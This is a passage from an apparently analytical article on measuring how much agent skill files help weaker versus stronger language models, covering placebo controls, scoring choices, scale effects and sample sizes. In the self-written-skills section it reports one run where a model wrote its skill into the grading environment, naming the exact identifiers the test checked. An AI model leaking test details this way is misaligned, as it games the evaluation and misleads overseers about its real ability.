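
On the ordinary tasks, searched skills did no better than placebos for any model. Out of 1,979 tasks, Haiku lost 77 more than it won with searched skills and 57 more than it won with placebos. Most of the loss with searched skills probably came from the extra text, but without the placebo arm, all of it would seem to come from bad advice. Sonnet lost nothing with placebos. Comparing the two models' raw gains would therefore mix how well they use skills with how much extra text hurts them. Subtracting each model's placebo effect removes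 the effect of the extra text.

On the other two sets, every model scored 0% whether it had no skills, placebos or skills found by search. For the research details, the right skill was in the library, but the search covered only titles and returned results such as a guide to monitoring software. With the needed skill in the prompt, the models passed most of the tasks.

These results favour the view that the know-how is in the skills, at least for short, explicit rules. Three of the four models applied the invented conventions almost perfectly. The exception was Haiku, although Sha and colleagues had labelled Gemini 3.5 Flash as the weak model. That label is doubtful, because Flash had a higher baseline than Sonnet 4.6 in SkillsBench. On research details, the best and worst models differ by only three tasks, which is too few to rank them.

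However, the tests leave out much of an agent's work. The models answered in a single attempt, without tools, and most of the tasks needed one rule or a few facts. A strong model's advantage may be in following a long procedure and noticing when something goes wrong, which these tasks hardly require. The number of invented-convention tasks also ranged from 43 for Gemini to 210 for Sonnet, so the pass rates in that column don't all come from the same set of tasks.

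### Why invented conventions are the cleanest test

An ordinary skill contains a mixture of things that a model knows, half knows and doesn't know, and the mixture differs between models. An invented convention removes this difference. No model can have learned it in training or work it out from the task, so every baseline is zero if the tasks are hard to guess. With the text also placed directly in context, the loading rate is 100%, and the formula reduces to:

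gain = 100% × (L − 0) = L

The gain is then how often the model understands and follows the skill. The gap between Haiku's 72% and Sonnet's 99% on the invented conventions can't come from prior knowledge or from failing to open a file. But the two models didn't attempt the same tasks, so the gap isn't a fair measure of the difference in how well they follow skills.

Very recent conventions, such as a file format published after every model's training data ends, make the test more realistic but less reliable. A strong model may guess the new format because it resembles an old one, and a model added to the experiment later may have seen the format in training. If the agent can search the web, it may find the documentation even in the arm without skills. The experimenter should therefore run the baseline for each model and check that its score is near zero.

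Invented rules can test how well a model follows something new, but not how much of a real skill's content it already knew. Matched pairs of tasks could test this, for example one using a standard checksum and one using an altered version. If a model gains much less from the skill on the standard version than on the altered one, it probably knew most of the content. The altered version should be as easy to carry out as the original, or the comparison will measure difficulty instead. A model's habit of using the familiar rule may also interfere with following the new one, so some conventions that resemble nothing in common use would be useful too.

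### Skills the model writes for itself

In principle, a test arm in which the model writes its own skills could show what it already knows. If the model does better with a good procedure it wrote itself, it had the know-how but didn't use it without prompting.

SkillsBench has an arm of this kind, and all three models in it did worse than with no skills at all:

| Model and harness | No skills | Self-written skills | Change |
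|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | −8.1 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | −11.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | −11.5 |

The procedure used two sessions. In the first, the model could inspect the task and had access to Anthropic's skill for writing skills. It was told to write reusable guidance and not to solve the task. In the second, the model started fresh and attempted the task with only the new skills installed.

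It is tempting to conclude that the models lacked the knowledge in the curated skills, which had raised the same three scores by 18 to 25 points. The audit by Li and colleagues found several other things going wrong:

- Ten of 12 audited runs in Codex and Gemini CLI never listed, read or mentioned the self-written skills.
- In Claude Code, writing the skill could use up the run. On a task to convert a 3D scene to another file format, the model produced a correct file while preparing the skill, but saved it in a temporary folder because its instructions told it not to solve the task.
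- Some skills contained confident mistakes. One stated that the measurements in a 3D scan were in millimetres, and the resulting mass was wrong by a factor of a thousand. (The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too, so part of this failure came from the test.)
- The clearest success was a leak. On a task to repair a web page, the model wrote its skill inside the environment used for grading, and named the exact faulty components and the identifiers that the test would check.

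These reasons don't fully explain the result. A run that ignores its skills should do about as well as one that has none, so unread skills can explain why scores didn't rise, but not why they fell by 11 points. Li and colleagues chose the audited runs for their extreme results, and the cause of the average loss may lie in runs they didn't examine.

A cleaner version would have the model write the skill in a separate sandbox, with its own time budget and practice tasks of the same kind instead of the test task. The experimenter would then place the skill directly in the context of a fresh session and compare the score with that of a placebo text of equal length. A gain over the placebo would show that the model could state useful knowledge it hadn't been applying. If the skill didn't beat the placebo, the result would be harder to interpret, because a model may be able to carry out a procedure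 it can't describe well.

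## Choosing a score that does not decide the answer

After matching the models, freezing the library and logging which skills each model opened, an experimenter still has to choose how to score the runs. That choice can determine which model seems to have gained more, even though the runs themselves don't change.

### Four ways to measure one gain

In the smallest version of the experiment, the weak model rose from 30% to 50% and the strong one from 60% to 80%. Both gained 20 percentage points, so the simple rule puts the know-how in the skills. Other measures of the same four scores disagree:

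| Measure | Weak model, 30% → 50% | Strong model, 60% → 80% | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 | 20 | Neither |
| Normalized gain | 29% | 50% | Strong |
| Log-odds | 0.85 | 0.98 | Strong, slightly |
| Ratio to baseline | 1.67 times | 1.33 times | Weak |

Percentage points count tasks. With the library, each model completes 20 more out of every 100.

Normalized gain divides the gain by the room left above the baseline:

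normalized gain = gain ÷ (100 − baseline)

The strong model gained 20 of the 40 points available to it, while the weak model gained 20 of 70. Normalized gain keeps a high baseline from counting against a model, but the calculation treats every remaining point as achievable. If a fifth of the tasks have faulty tests that no agent can pass, 80% is the maximum score, yet the strong model's normalized gain at that score is only 50%. The measure is also inconsistent when skills do harm, because the same 10-point loss gives a normalized gain of −100% from a baseline of 90% but −12.5% from a baseline of 20%.

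Log-odds compare the chance of success with the chance of failure:

log-odds = ln(chance of success ÷ chance of failure)

In log-odds, a score of 30% is ln(0.3 ÷ 0.7) = −0.85 and a score of 50% is ln(1) = 0, so the weak model gained 0.85. A gain of 0.69 doubles the odds of success at any baseline. The idea behind this scale is that the same improvement in a model's underlying proficiency changes its score most when the score is near 50%. An improvement of 1 in log-odds raises a score from 5% to 12.5%, from 50% to 73.1%, or from 95% to 98.1%.

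The small changes at the two ends are floor and ceiling effects. Near the floor, a model fails most tasks by a wide margin, so a little help rarely turns a failure into a success. Near the ceiling, few failures are left to fix. Log-odds correct for both effects, but only if equal gains in proficiency produce equal gains in log-odds, which nobody can check from the four scores alone.

Measuring gain as a ratio to the baseline favours weak models, because the same rise in points is proportionally larger when the baseline is lower. Li notes that the studies reporting larger relative gains for weaker models define "gain" in different ways, so some of that pattern may result from how gain is calculated.

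### SkillForgeBench's loose and strict scores

*SkillForgeBench*, published in October 2026, shows how much the choice of score matters. It has 842 tasks, each built from a different published skill, in five areas such as technology and business. Eight models attempted the tasks in the OpenHands harness, with and without the skill. Each task has a checklist of typically about eight requirements for the finished files, and a judge model (GPT-5.5) marks each requirement as met or not.

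The loose score is the share of requirements met, averaged over tasks. The strict score is the share of tasks on which the agent met every requirement. An agent that meets nine of a task's ten requirements gets 90% for that task on the loose score and 0% on the strict one.

On loose scores, all eight models gained between 5.1 and 7.4 points. On strict scores, the gains ranged from 5.8 points for Haiku 4.5 to 19.2 for Opus 4.8, and they increased almost linearly with the models' strict baselines (correlation 0.97). The paper concludes that skills widen the gap between models, and that outside guidance can't be a "standalone substitute for internal knowledge" because following it well takes strong internal knowledge.

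The first half of that conclusion describes the strict scores correctly. The second half is a claim about why they differ, and we first need to rule out a more mundane explanation, which is that the extra requirements Opus met were more often the last ones a task was missing.

### What ten requirements do to equal gains

A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that every task has ten requirements and that a model meets each one independently, with a chance equal to its loose score. Its strict score is then the loose score raised to the tenth power:

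- Haiku 4.5: 0.643¹⁰ = 1.2% without skills and 0.700¹⁰ = 2.8% with them, a gain of 1.6 points
- Opus 4.8: 0.798¹⁰ = 10.5% without skills and 0.857¹⁰ = 21.4% with them, a gain of 10.9 points

The gains under the loose score were 5.7 and 5.9 points. The calculation does not assume that Opus is better at using skills, yet Opus still gains almost seven times as much.

The next table repeats this for all eight models, ordered by strict baseline. The last three columns are calculated here from the published scores, and SkillForgeBench does not report them.

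| Model | Loose score | Strict score | Strict gain implied by ten requirements | Strict gain in log-odds | Loose gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 79.8 → 85.7 (+5.9) | 21.7 → 40.9 (+19.2) | +10.9 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| GLM-5.2 | 76.9 → 84.1 (+7.2) | 20.0 → 36.8 (+16.8) | +10.5 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 75.3 → 81.5 (+6.2) | 15.0 → 28.5 (+13.5) | +7.1 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Hy3 | 73.9 → 80.9 (+7.0) | 14.0 → 27.3 (+13.3) | +7.2 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
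| Kimi K2.6 | 72.2 → 78.1 (+5.9) | 11.2 → 20.1 (+8.9) | +4.6 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 71.8 → 79.2 (+7.4) | 8.9 → 18.4 (+9.5) | +6.1 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.3 → 70.0 (+5.7) | 6.8 → 12.6 (+5.8) | +1.6 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 66.6 → 71.7 (+5.1) | 5.3 → 13.3 (+8.0) | +1.9 | 1.00 | 0.24 |

The models rank in almost the same order by implied gain as by real strict gain. Only Sonnet and Hy3 swap places. The checklist alone could produce most of the trend.

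The implied gains are also too small for every model, partly because the assumption of independence is wrong. On the 108 tasks with ten or more requirements, Opus had a strict score of 24.1% without skills and 40.7% with them, far above the 10.5% and 21.4% in the calculation. Its mistakes probably cluster, so that some runs miss several requirements and others miss none. (Haiku's scores on the same tasks were 2.8% and 6.5%.)

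We can allow for this by finding the exponent that converts each model's loose baseline score into its strict one, which is 6.8 for Opus and 6.1 for Haiku. Applying the same exponents to the loose scores with skills predicts strict gains of 13.5 points for Opus and 4.6 for Haiku, a difference of 8.9. The actual difference was 13.4, so about two thirds of Opus's advantage over Haiku follows from the way a checklist turns loose scores into strict ones.

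### What log-odds change

Measuring the strict gains in log-odds lowers their correlation with the strict baseline from 0.97 to about 0.15. Qwen, which had the lowest strict baseline, has the largest log-odds gain, and Haiku and Kimi tie for the smallest.

The loose scores, however, are evidence against calling the widening gap an artefact. Their gains were only moderately correlated with the loose baseline when measured in points, at 0.45, but the correlation was about 0.87 in log-odds. Switching to log-odds strengthened the trend in the loose scores, even though it removed the trend from the other score.

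The gap between the models' gains also varies by area. On technology tasks, Opus gained 10.1 strict points and Haiku gained 4.3, but their gains in log-odds were nearly equal, at 0.65 and 0.63. On the 113 tasks about knowledge work, such as research and teaching, Opus gained much more than Haiku on both scales, with gains of 30.1 and 5.3 points, or 1.25 and 0.47 in log-odds.

Log-odds also become unstable near the floor. The SkillForgeBench team had a second judge, Sonnet 5.5, re-mark the runs of three models on 50 tasks. It was harsher than GPT-5.5. These are the strict scores for two of the models, with the gains in log-odds added:

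| Judge | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28% → 52% (1.02) | 16% → 20% (0.27) |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 12% → 30% (1.15) | 2% → 8% (1.45) |

Opus gains more in log-odds with one judge, and Gemini gains more with the other. Gemini's large gain comes from completing four tasks instead of one. Both judges ranked the models in the same order, so checking only the rankings would not have revealed that the choice of judge changes which model gains more.

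SkillForgeBench gives good evidence that Opus finished many more extra tasks than Haiku, and fair evidence that Opus also used the skills somewhat better. It doesn't establish that stronger models generally use skills better, because the trend across all eight models depends heavily on the choice of score and scale.

### Results that survive a change of scale

Psychologists met this problem decades ago in memory experiments, where they measured how often people recalled a word but wanted to know how much information they had kept. Loftus (1978) pointed out in *On interpretation of interactions* that nobody knew how recall related to information, except that more information should mean more recall. Over time, two groups could lose the same amount of information but different amounts of recall, or different amounts of information but the same amount of recall.

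*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an example. On a 100 km drive, going from 40 to 50 km/h and going from 60 to 70 km/h are equal increases in speed, but the first saves 30 minutes and the second about 14. Whether the two changes count as equal depends on whether one measures speed or travel time.

An interaction is a difference between effects, such as the difference of gains. It is removable if some stretching or squeezing of the scale, with the order of the scores unchanged, would make the effects equal. Loftus showed that the only interactions safe from this are the ones that cross, where the order of two conditions reverses. Applied to weak and strong models, the rule sorts the possible results like this:

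- **Both models gain and the strong one stays ahead.** The difference of gains is removable. So is the absence of a difference, which means that even a finding of equal gains holds only on the scale that produced it.
- **Skills help one model and harm the other.** This survives every change of scale. The original spreadsheet skill raised GPT-5.4's score and lowered GPT-5.4 mini's, and no rescaling can turn a fall into a rise.
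- **The weak model overtakes the strong one.** This survives too, because rescaling can't change which score is higher.
- **The weak model gains exactly nothing and the strong one gains something.** In principle this survives, since zero stays zero on any scale. Wagenmakers and colleagues call such cases borderline, because it takes strong evidence to show that an effect is really zero. Tasks that are far too hard for the weak model will make almost any library look useless to it.

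The Opus and Haiku results belong to the first group. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) offers another way to see this. A table with two models and two arms has three effects, and the smallest is always uninterpretable when the scale is unknown. For the strict scores of Opus and Haiku, the effect of the model is 21.6 points, the effect of the skills is 12.5, and the interaction is 6.7 (half the difference between the gains, by the usual convention), so the interaction is the smallest.

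Interactions that rescaling can remove are common, and few researchers seem to notice them. Wagenmakers and colleagues classified 66 interactions from a year of a journal on ageing, and only four clearly could not be removed this way. When they showed examples to 100 psychology students and academics, four recognised the removable one.

When two models have similar baselines, the comparison of their gains depends much less on the choice of score. Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, compared earlier, have baselines 0.4 points apart and final scores 15.4 points apart. Their gains would be equal only on a scale where those two gaps were the same size. Wagenmakers and colleagues recommend deliberately matching the baselines of the groups being compared. An experimenter could do this by giving the stronger model harder tasks, but the two models would then be using different skills on different work. It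 is usually more practical to compare models that already have similar baselines or, where none exist, to check that the result holds in points, normalized gain and log-odds.

Switching between strict and loose scores can create or remove a crossing, where one model starts behind another and ends ahead, because the two scores can rank the same runs differently. Rescaling a score cannot do this because it preserves the ranking. In SkillForgeBench, Qwen starts behind Haiku and ends ahead on strict scores, but leads throughout on loose scores. Gemini overtakes Kimi on loose scores but stays behind on strict ones. All these margins are small enough to be due to chance, so neither crossing is a sound basis for a theory.

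### Why finished tasks still matter

Someone who uses agents could reply that the difference in fully completed tasks matters to them whatever its cause. With skills, Opus met every requirement on about 162 more of the 842 tasks, and Haiku did so on about 49 more. When a file is missing even one item, the user has to find and fix it.

This is right, and Wagenmakers and colleagues accept the same reply about memory experiments. They object only to inferring the underlying process from the observed scores. The strict difference is a fact about finished tasks, but it is doubtful evidence that a strong model has more of the know-how needed to follow a skill.

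Rohrer and Arslan use simulated data in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* to show how a practical decision can settle the choice of scale. A mentoring scheme lowers the share of remote staff who quit from 4.5% to 1.1%, and the share of on-site staff who quit from 46.0% to 32.1%. The scheme helps on-site staff more in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4), but it helps remote staff more in log-odds and in the proportion of resignations prevented (76% against 30%). A company that wants to keep as many people as possible this year should mentor the on-site staff. If it expects the unusual pressure on them to end soon, log-odds may be a better guide to where mentoring works best.

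The same approach works for skills:

| Question | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| How many more jobs will the agent finish without correction? | Strict score, in percentage points |
| How much correcting will be left for people? | Loose score, or the time that corrections take |
| What share of the remaining failures did the skills remove? | Normalized gain |
| Do the skills help both models equally, allowing for where they started? | Log-odds, checked against the other scales |

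The number of attempts also matters. Li describes a case in which skills transferred to a Qwen model raised the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeded, but lowered the average over the four. The skills encouraged the model to explore. They would be useful to someone who can check four answers and keep the best, but not to someone who runs the agent once.

### Requirements taken from the skill

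A score can also favour the arm with skills because of what it counts. To write its checklists, the SkillForgeBench team had GPT-5.5 attempt each task once with the skill and once without. Another agent drafted requirements from the differences between the two runs, and two human experts edited those requirements. The drafting instructions say that a weaker model without the skill may score zero on the requirements meant to detect the skill's influence, and that this is correct by design.

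The requests follow a similar plan. The model that writes them has to use the skill's own terms without explaining them, so that an agent with the skill recognises what to do and an agent without it may get it wrong. According to the instructions, this gap is "the whole point". In one task, the user asks for an analysis of nickel supply with "hard cut / half success / soft landing layers" but doesn't define them, and one of the ten requirements is that the agent model those layers.

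The results fit this design. When the requirements concerned only whether the agent had produced the deliverable, skills raised the loose scores by 0.9 to 2.7 points, depending on the model. When they concerned the prescribed structure of the output, the gains were 7.1 to 8.7 points. Much of the measured benefit is therefore knowledge of how the skill's author wants things laid out. (Shaposhnikov and colleagues likewise found that their gains came mainly from the marks for following the skill.)

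That benefits a company whose own template is in the skill, but it is little evidence that the agent has become more capable, because an agent can hardly meet a convention it has never seen. Two quite different models can also look alike, because both lack the conventions at first and both gain from the skill. A checklist built around what changed for GPT-5.5 may give too little weight to steps that GPT-5.5 takes unprompted but a weak model has to learn from the skill.

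People who haven't read the skill can write a better checklist of what a good result requires, and the request can state any convention the agent couldn't guess. Requirements that come only from the skill can go into a separate score. SkillForgeBench already does this for requirements about the agent's working process, which it scores only in runs with skills and excludes from the gain.

### Tasks lost behind a net gain

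Even a well-chosen score hides losses when it reports only the average change, because tasks that the model newly fails with skills cancel out tasks that it newly solves. In *The Regression Tax*, Tank and Nama (2026) counted both. They ran three pairings of model and harness on 486 office tasks, once without skills and once with each of three libraries, for 5,832 runs in all. Across the comparisons, the libraries turned 553 failures into successes and 324 successes into failures, so the losses cancelled 59% of the gains. Every library turned at least two successes into failures in every comparison.

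In one of them, MiniMax M2.7 had to find the change in US public-works spending between 1934 and 1946. Without skills, it read the 1934 figure as 549 million dollars and answered correctly. With a library installed, a skill for navigating the documents led it to a different figure, 949 million, so its answer was wrong even though it subtracted correctly. Tank and Nama traced 59 of the 81 losses on such document questions to this kind of error, in which the skill's procedure replaced a correct reading of the source.

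The two counts can change the interpretation of a difference between models. These are the results on 392 spreadsheet tasks, with libraries that Anthropic's skill-writing skill produced:

| | MiniMax M2.7 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Newly solved with skills | 62 | 59 |
| Newly failed with skills | 35 | 16 |
| Net gain | +27 | +43 |

With its library, MiniMax solved slightly more new tasks than Sonnet, but its net gain was smaller because it also failed 14% of the tasks it had solved before, compared with 6% for Sonnet. A library author who saw only the net gain might add more instructions for MiniMax, when it would be better to find out which existing ones cause these failures. The comparison isn't a clean test of the two models, though, because each had its own harness and a library based on its own failures.

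Some of the changes in both directions are also due to chance. Each task ran only once per condition, and an agent that solves a task half the time will often switch between success and failure even if the skills have no effect. A second set of runs without skills would show how many switches to expect from chance.

Pass-or-fail scores miss other changes. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) compared 1,946 pairs of runs, with and without a skill, using a partial score from 0 to 1. With the official result unchanged, the partial score rose by more than 0.10 in 20.9% of pairs and fell by more than 0.10 in 18.7%. Repeating the test moved scores by only about 0.037, so most of these changes are probably not just scoring noise. An unchanged pass-or-fail score can therefore hide a skill that helps on some tasks and hurts on others.

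A faulty grader can lower some models' scores more than others. The automatic grader in Tank and Nama's spreadsheet tests couldn't calculate some modern Excel functions, so it failed workbooks whose formulas were right. When Tank and Nama opened the failed files in a full spreadsheet program, they found that 226 were correct. GPT-5.4 mini wrote such formulas far more often than the other models. After the correction, its score with the Anthropic-style library rose from 67.6% to 78.6%, while Sonnet's rose from 81.1% to 84.9%, which cut the gap between them from 13.5 points to 6.3. The corrected table covers only the runs with skills, so it doesn't show how the correction changed the gains from adding them. Finding a fault like this requires checking failed files from every model, both with and without skills.

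## How many tasks and repeats the comparison needs

An agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so every score depends partly on luck. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of twelve agent setups ten times on the same 500 software repair tasks. Each setup's best and worst scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Scores varied even at temperature zero, which in theory makes a model's output deterministic. A difference between two gains combines four such scores, so it is much noisier than any one score.

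### From one score to a difference of gains

Suppose the experiment has 87 tasks and three trials of each task per cell, the size that Li and colleagues used for SkillsBench. A cell is one model in one arm, and all four cells have pass rates near 40%. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured value and the true one, builds up like this:

1. A single trial scores 1 with a chance of 0.4 and 0 otherwise. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.
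2. A cell averages 87 × 3 = 261 trials. If they are independent, the variance of the average is 0.24 ÷ 261, and its square root is 0.030. The standard error of one score is therefore 3.0 points.
3. A gain is one score minus another. Independent errors don't cancel when you subtract, so the variances add, and the standard error is √(3.03² + 3.03²) = 4.3 points.
4. The difference of gains subtracts one gain from the other, which gives √(4.29² + 4.29²) = 6.1 points.

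A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 12 points here. If the strong model gained 8 points more than the weak one, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −4 to 20 points. Measuring the difference between the two gains as precisely as a single score would take four times as many trials in every cell.

### How the tasks change the figure

The calculation behind the 6.1 points makes the simplifying assumptions that every task is equally hard and that the four cells are independent. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and a model passes some almost every time and fails others almost every time, so repeats disagree less often than the calculation assumes. But three trials of one task also give less information about other tasks than single trials of three tasks would. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against pooling repeated answers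 as if each came from a separate question.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that one simple curve describes how pass chances vary between questions on many tests. It implies that about half of the 0.24 comes from luck on a given task and half from differences in difficulty. One of the agents tested by Bjarnason and colleagues fits this well. It averaged 34.4%, and its ten scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as the curve predicts, whereas equally hard tasks would give 2.1. (Other agents varied somewhat more or less than predicted.)

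Running all four cells on the same tasks removes the differences in difficulty that the cells share. With a separate set of 87 tasks for each cell, the standard error would be 8.6 points. With the same tasks, what remains is luck and any real variation in the difference of gains, since one skill may help only the strong model and another only the weak one. Extending Miller's formula from two scores to four gives:

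standard error = √[(V + R ÷ K) ÷ n]

Here n is the number of tasks and K the number of trials per task in each cell. R is the luck in a single trial, summed over the four cells (4 × 0.12 = 0.48). V is the variance, from task to task, of the true difference of gains. Nobody knows V in advance, so the table tries several values for 87 tasks and three trials:

| Standard deviation of the true difference between tasks | Standard error |
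|---|---|
| 0 points | 4.3 points |
| 30 points | 5.4 points |
| 40 points | 6.1 points |
| 50 points | 6.9 points |

The simple calculation is therefore about right if the true difference typically varies by 40 points between tasks. Someone who cares only about these 87 tasks can use 4.3, because they aren't generalising to others. Most people want to know about other tasks of the same kind, so they have to include V.

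### Detecting a 5-point difference

Detecting a difference 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). With a standard error of 6.1, that is 17 points. For a 5-point difference, the simple calculation gives:

trials per cell = 2.8² × (4 × 0.24) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 3,000

With 87 tasks, this requires 35 trials per task in each of the four cells, or 12,180 runs in total, compared with 1,044 at three trials per task. If half the variance comes from differences in difficulty between tasks, and the conclusion only has to hold for these 87 tasks, 18 trials per task in each cell are enough.

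For a conclusion about tasks in general, no number of repeats on 87 tasks may be enough. If the true difference varies by 40 points between tasks, unlimited repeats still leave a standard error of 4.3 points, so the experiment can't reliably detect anything below 12. More tasks are the only solution:

| Trials per task in each cell | Tasks needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,010 | 8,040 |
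| 3 | 1,005 | 12,060 |
| 10 | 654 | 26,160 |

Single trials on many tasks take the fewest runs. But every new task needs a reliable grader and a suitable skill, which can take far more work than another run, so a few repeats per task are often a sensible compromise. The first few repeats also help considerably. Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, random variation in their answers usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions. On a programming test with 164 problems, pairing the models' answers and averaging repeats reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. A difference of gains may not behave the same way, because skills may suit some tasks much better than others. A pilot with several trials per task can estimate both R and V.

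*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues in which detecting a 2-point improvement on 500 tasks takes about 9 runs of the whole test, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. Detecting a difference of the same size between two gains would take about twice as many runs, because a difference of gains has twice the variance of a single comparison.

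### The paired bootstrap over tasks

An experimenter with real data can estimate the error without assuming a pass rate or a value for V. The first step is to reduce each task to a single number. If the strong model goes from one pass in three to three in three, and the weak model from none to one, their gains are 67 and 33 points and the task's difference of gains is 33. The bootstrap then works as follows:

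1. Draw 87 tasks at random from the 87, putting each one back after drawing it. Some tasks will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Average the differences of gains for the tasks drawn.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the averages.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the 95% interval.

The bootstrap is paired because each draw of a task includes all four of its scores. Dong and colleagues plan the same procedure for gains in SkillBuffBench, using the same drawn tasks in every condition. Drawing whole tasks also avoids counting three trials of one task as three separate tasks.

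For a plain average, dividing the standard deviation of the 87 differences by √87 gives nearly the same standard error as the bootstrap. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities without a simple formula, such as normalized gain, but it can't make up for a shortage of tasks. The first version of SkillBuffBench had four tasks, which allow only 35 different combinations, however many times a computer resamples them.

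Tasks can also be related. If ten tasks use the same skill, a mistake in that skill can affect all ten, so the experimenter should draw skills with all their tasks instead of drawing tasks separately. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. Understated standard errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

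### Why finding no difference does not show equal gains

Suppose the strong model gains 12 points and the weak model gains 7, each with a standard error of 4.3. The strong model's 95% interval runs from about 4 to 20 and excludes zero, while the weak model's runs from about −1 to 15 and includes it. It would be a mistake to conclude that the skills helped only the strong model. *Interaction effect*, an article on this mistake, points out that a non-significant change in one group doesn't show that the group didn't change. The two models should be compared by the difference between their gains, which is 5 points, with a 95% interval from about −7 to 17.

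An interval from −7 to 17 is compatible with equal gains, but also with a much larger gain for the strong model, so it would also be a mistake to conclude from the 5-point difference that the gains are equal.

An equivalence test can provide evidence for equal gains. The experimenter decides in advance how large a difference would matter, and then tests whether the data rule out differences beyond that margin in both directions. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, describe a simple way to read the result: at the usual 5% level, the two gains are equivalent if the 90% interval lies entirely within the margin. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, lists four possible outcomes when researchers also run the ordinary test for a difference. With a margin of 5 points either way, they could look like this:

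| Difference of gains | Standard error | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | −1.8 to 3.8 | −2.3 to 4.3 | Equal within the margin |
| 9 | 1.7 | 6.2 to 11.8 | 5.7 to 12.3 | Different |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.4 to 4.6 | 1.0 to 5.0 | Different, but too little to matter |
| 1 | 6.1 | −9.0 to 11.0 | −11.0 to 13.0 | Undecided |

The last row has the standard error from the worked case. With 87 tasks and three trials each, even a measured difference of zero would have a 90% interval of about ±10 points, which is too wide to establish equality within 5 points. If the gains really are equal, an 80% chance of establishing equality within that margin requires about 3,300 trials per cell, slightly more than detecting a 5-point difference does.

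The margin should be based on the decision being made, for example the smallest difference that would change which model a company buys. When no such figure exists, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect the study has enough power to test. That would be poor advice here because the margin would be nearly 18 points. If one model gained 15 points and the other gained nothing, the true difference would still be within the margin.

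A comparison can also miss a difference when the baseline score is already near the maximum. In *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?*, İşcan (2026) tested a skill that tells a model to try to refute its own code. İşcan had predicted an improvement of at least 5 points, but Sonnet 4.6 already passed 95.1% of the problems without the skill, so it could gain at most 4.9. İşcan rightly describes the result as a failure to detect an effect, not as evidence of no effect. A very small model, scored on the best of eight attempts, gained 21.9 points with the skill, rising from 34.8% to 56.7%, but it also gained 19.5 points with a placebo of matching length.

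### Gains plotted against their own baseline

Plotting gain against baseline across many models gives a slope that is biased downward, because bad luck in a model's baseline runs lowers its baseline score and also inflates its measured gain.

Take four models that all truly score 40% without skills and 55% with them. Luck moves each measured score up or down by 3 points:

| Model | Measured baseline | Measured with skills | Measured gain |
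|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37 | 52 | 15 |
| B | 37 | 58 | 21 |
| C | 43 | 52 | 9 |
| D | 43 | 58 | 15 |

The models with low baselines appear to gain 18 points on average and those with high baselines 12, although all four actually have the same strength and the same gain. The correlation between baseline and gain is −0.71. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, 2013) gives −1/√2 as the general result for two unrelated measurements with equal variance. It also describes the bias in medicine, where many trials of blood-pressure drugs found larger falls in patients who started with higher pressure. Researchers concluded that the drugs worked better in those patients, but the pattern disappeared under a suitable analysis.

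The bias is smaller when the models differ more in true strength. If they all truly gain the same amount, the expected slope of measured gain against measured baseline is −k, where k is the share of the variance in measured baselines that comes from error. If the standard deviation is 9 points for true baselines and 3 points for errors, k is 9 ÷ (81 + 9) = 0.1, so a model that starts 10 points higher appears to gain 1 point less. For closely related models whose true baselines have a standard deviation of only 3 points, k is 0.5, and a model that starts 10 points higher appears to gain 5 points less.

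There are several remedies:

- **Separate runs.** Run each model six times without skills, use three runs to place it on the horizontal axis and the other three to calculate its gain. The same luck then can't enter both. Error in the horizontal position still flattens the slope toward zero.
- **An outside measure of strength.** Scores on other tasks also avoid the shared luck, and they deal with a problem that separate runs leave in place, which is that the chosen tasks may happen to suit one model.
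- **Blomqvist's correction.** The corrected slope is (measured slope + k) ÷ (1 − k). With k = 0.1, a measured slope of −0.30 becomes −0.22. Chiolero and colleagues found this accurate in simulations, provided the estimate of k was accurate too.
- **Oldham's method.** This plots the gain against the average of the scores with and without skills. In the example above, it gives a correlation of zero. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* notes that this happens whenever the two sets of scores vary equally. But if true gains differ for reasons unrelated to the baseline, the scores with skills will vary more and the method will show an upward slope.

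An outside measure is the best choice when one exists, since it requires no estimate of the error and no extra baseline runs.

### Why related models are not independent evidence

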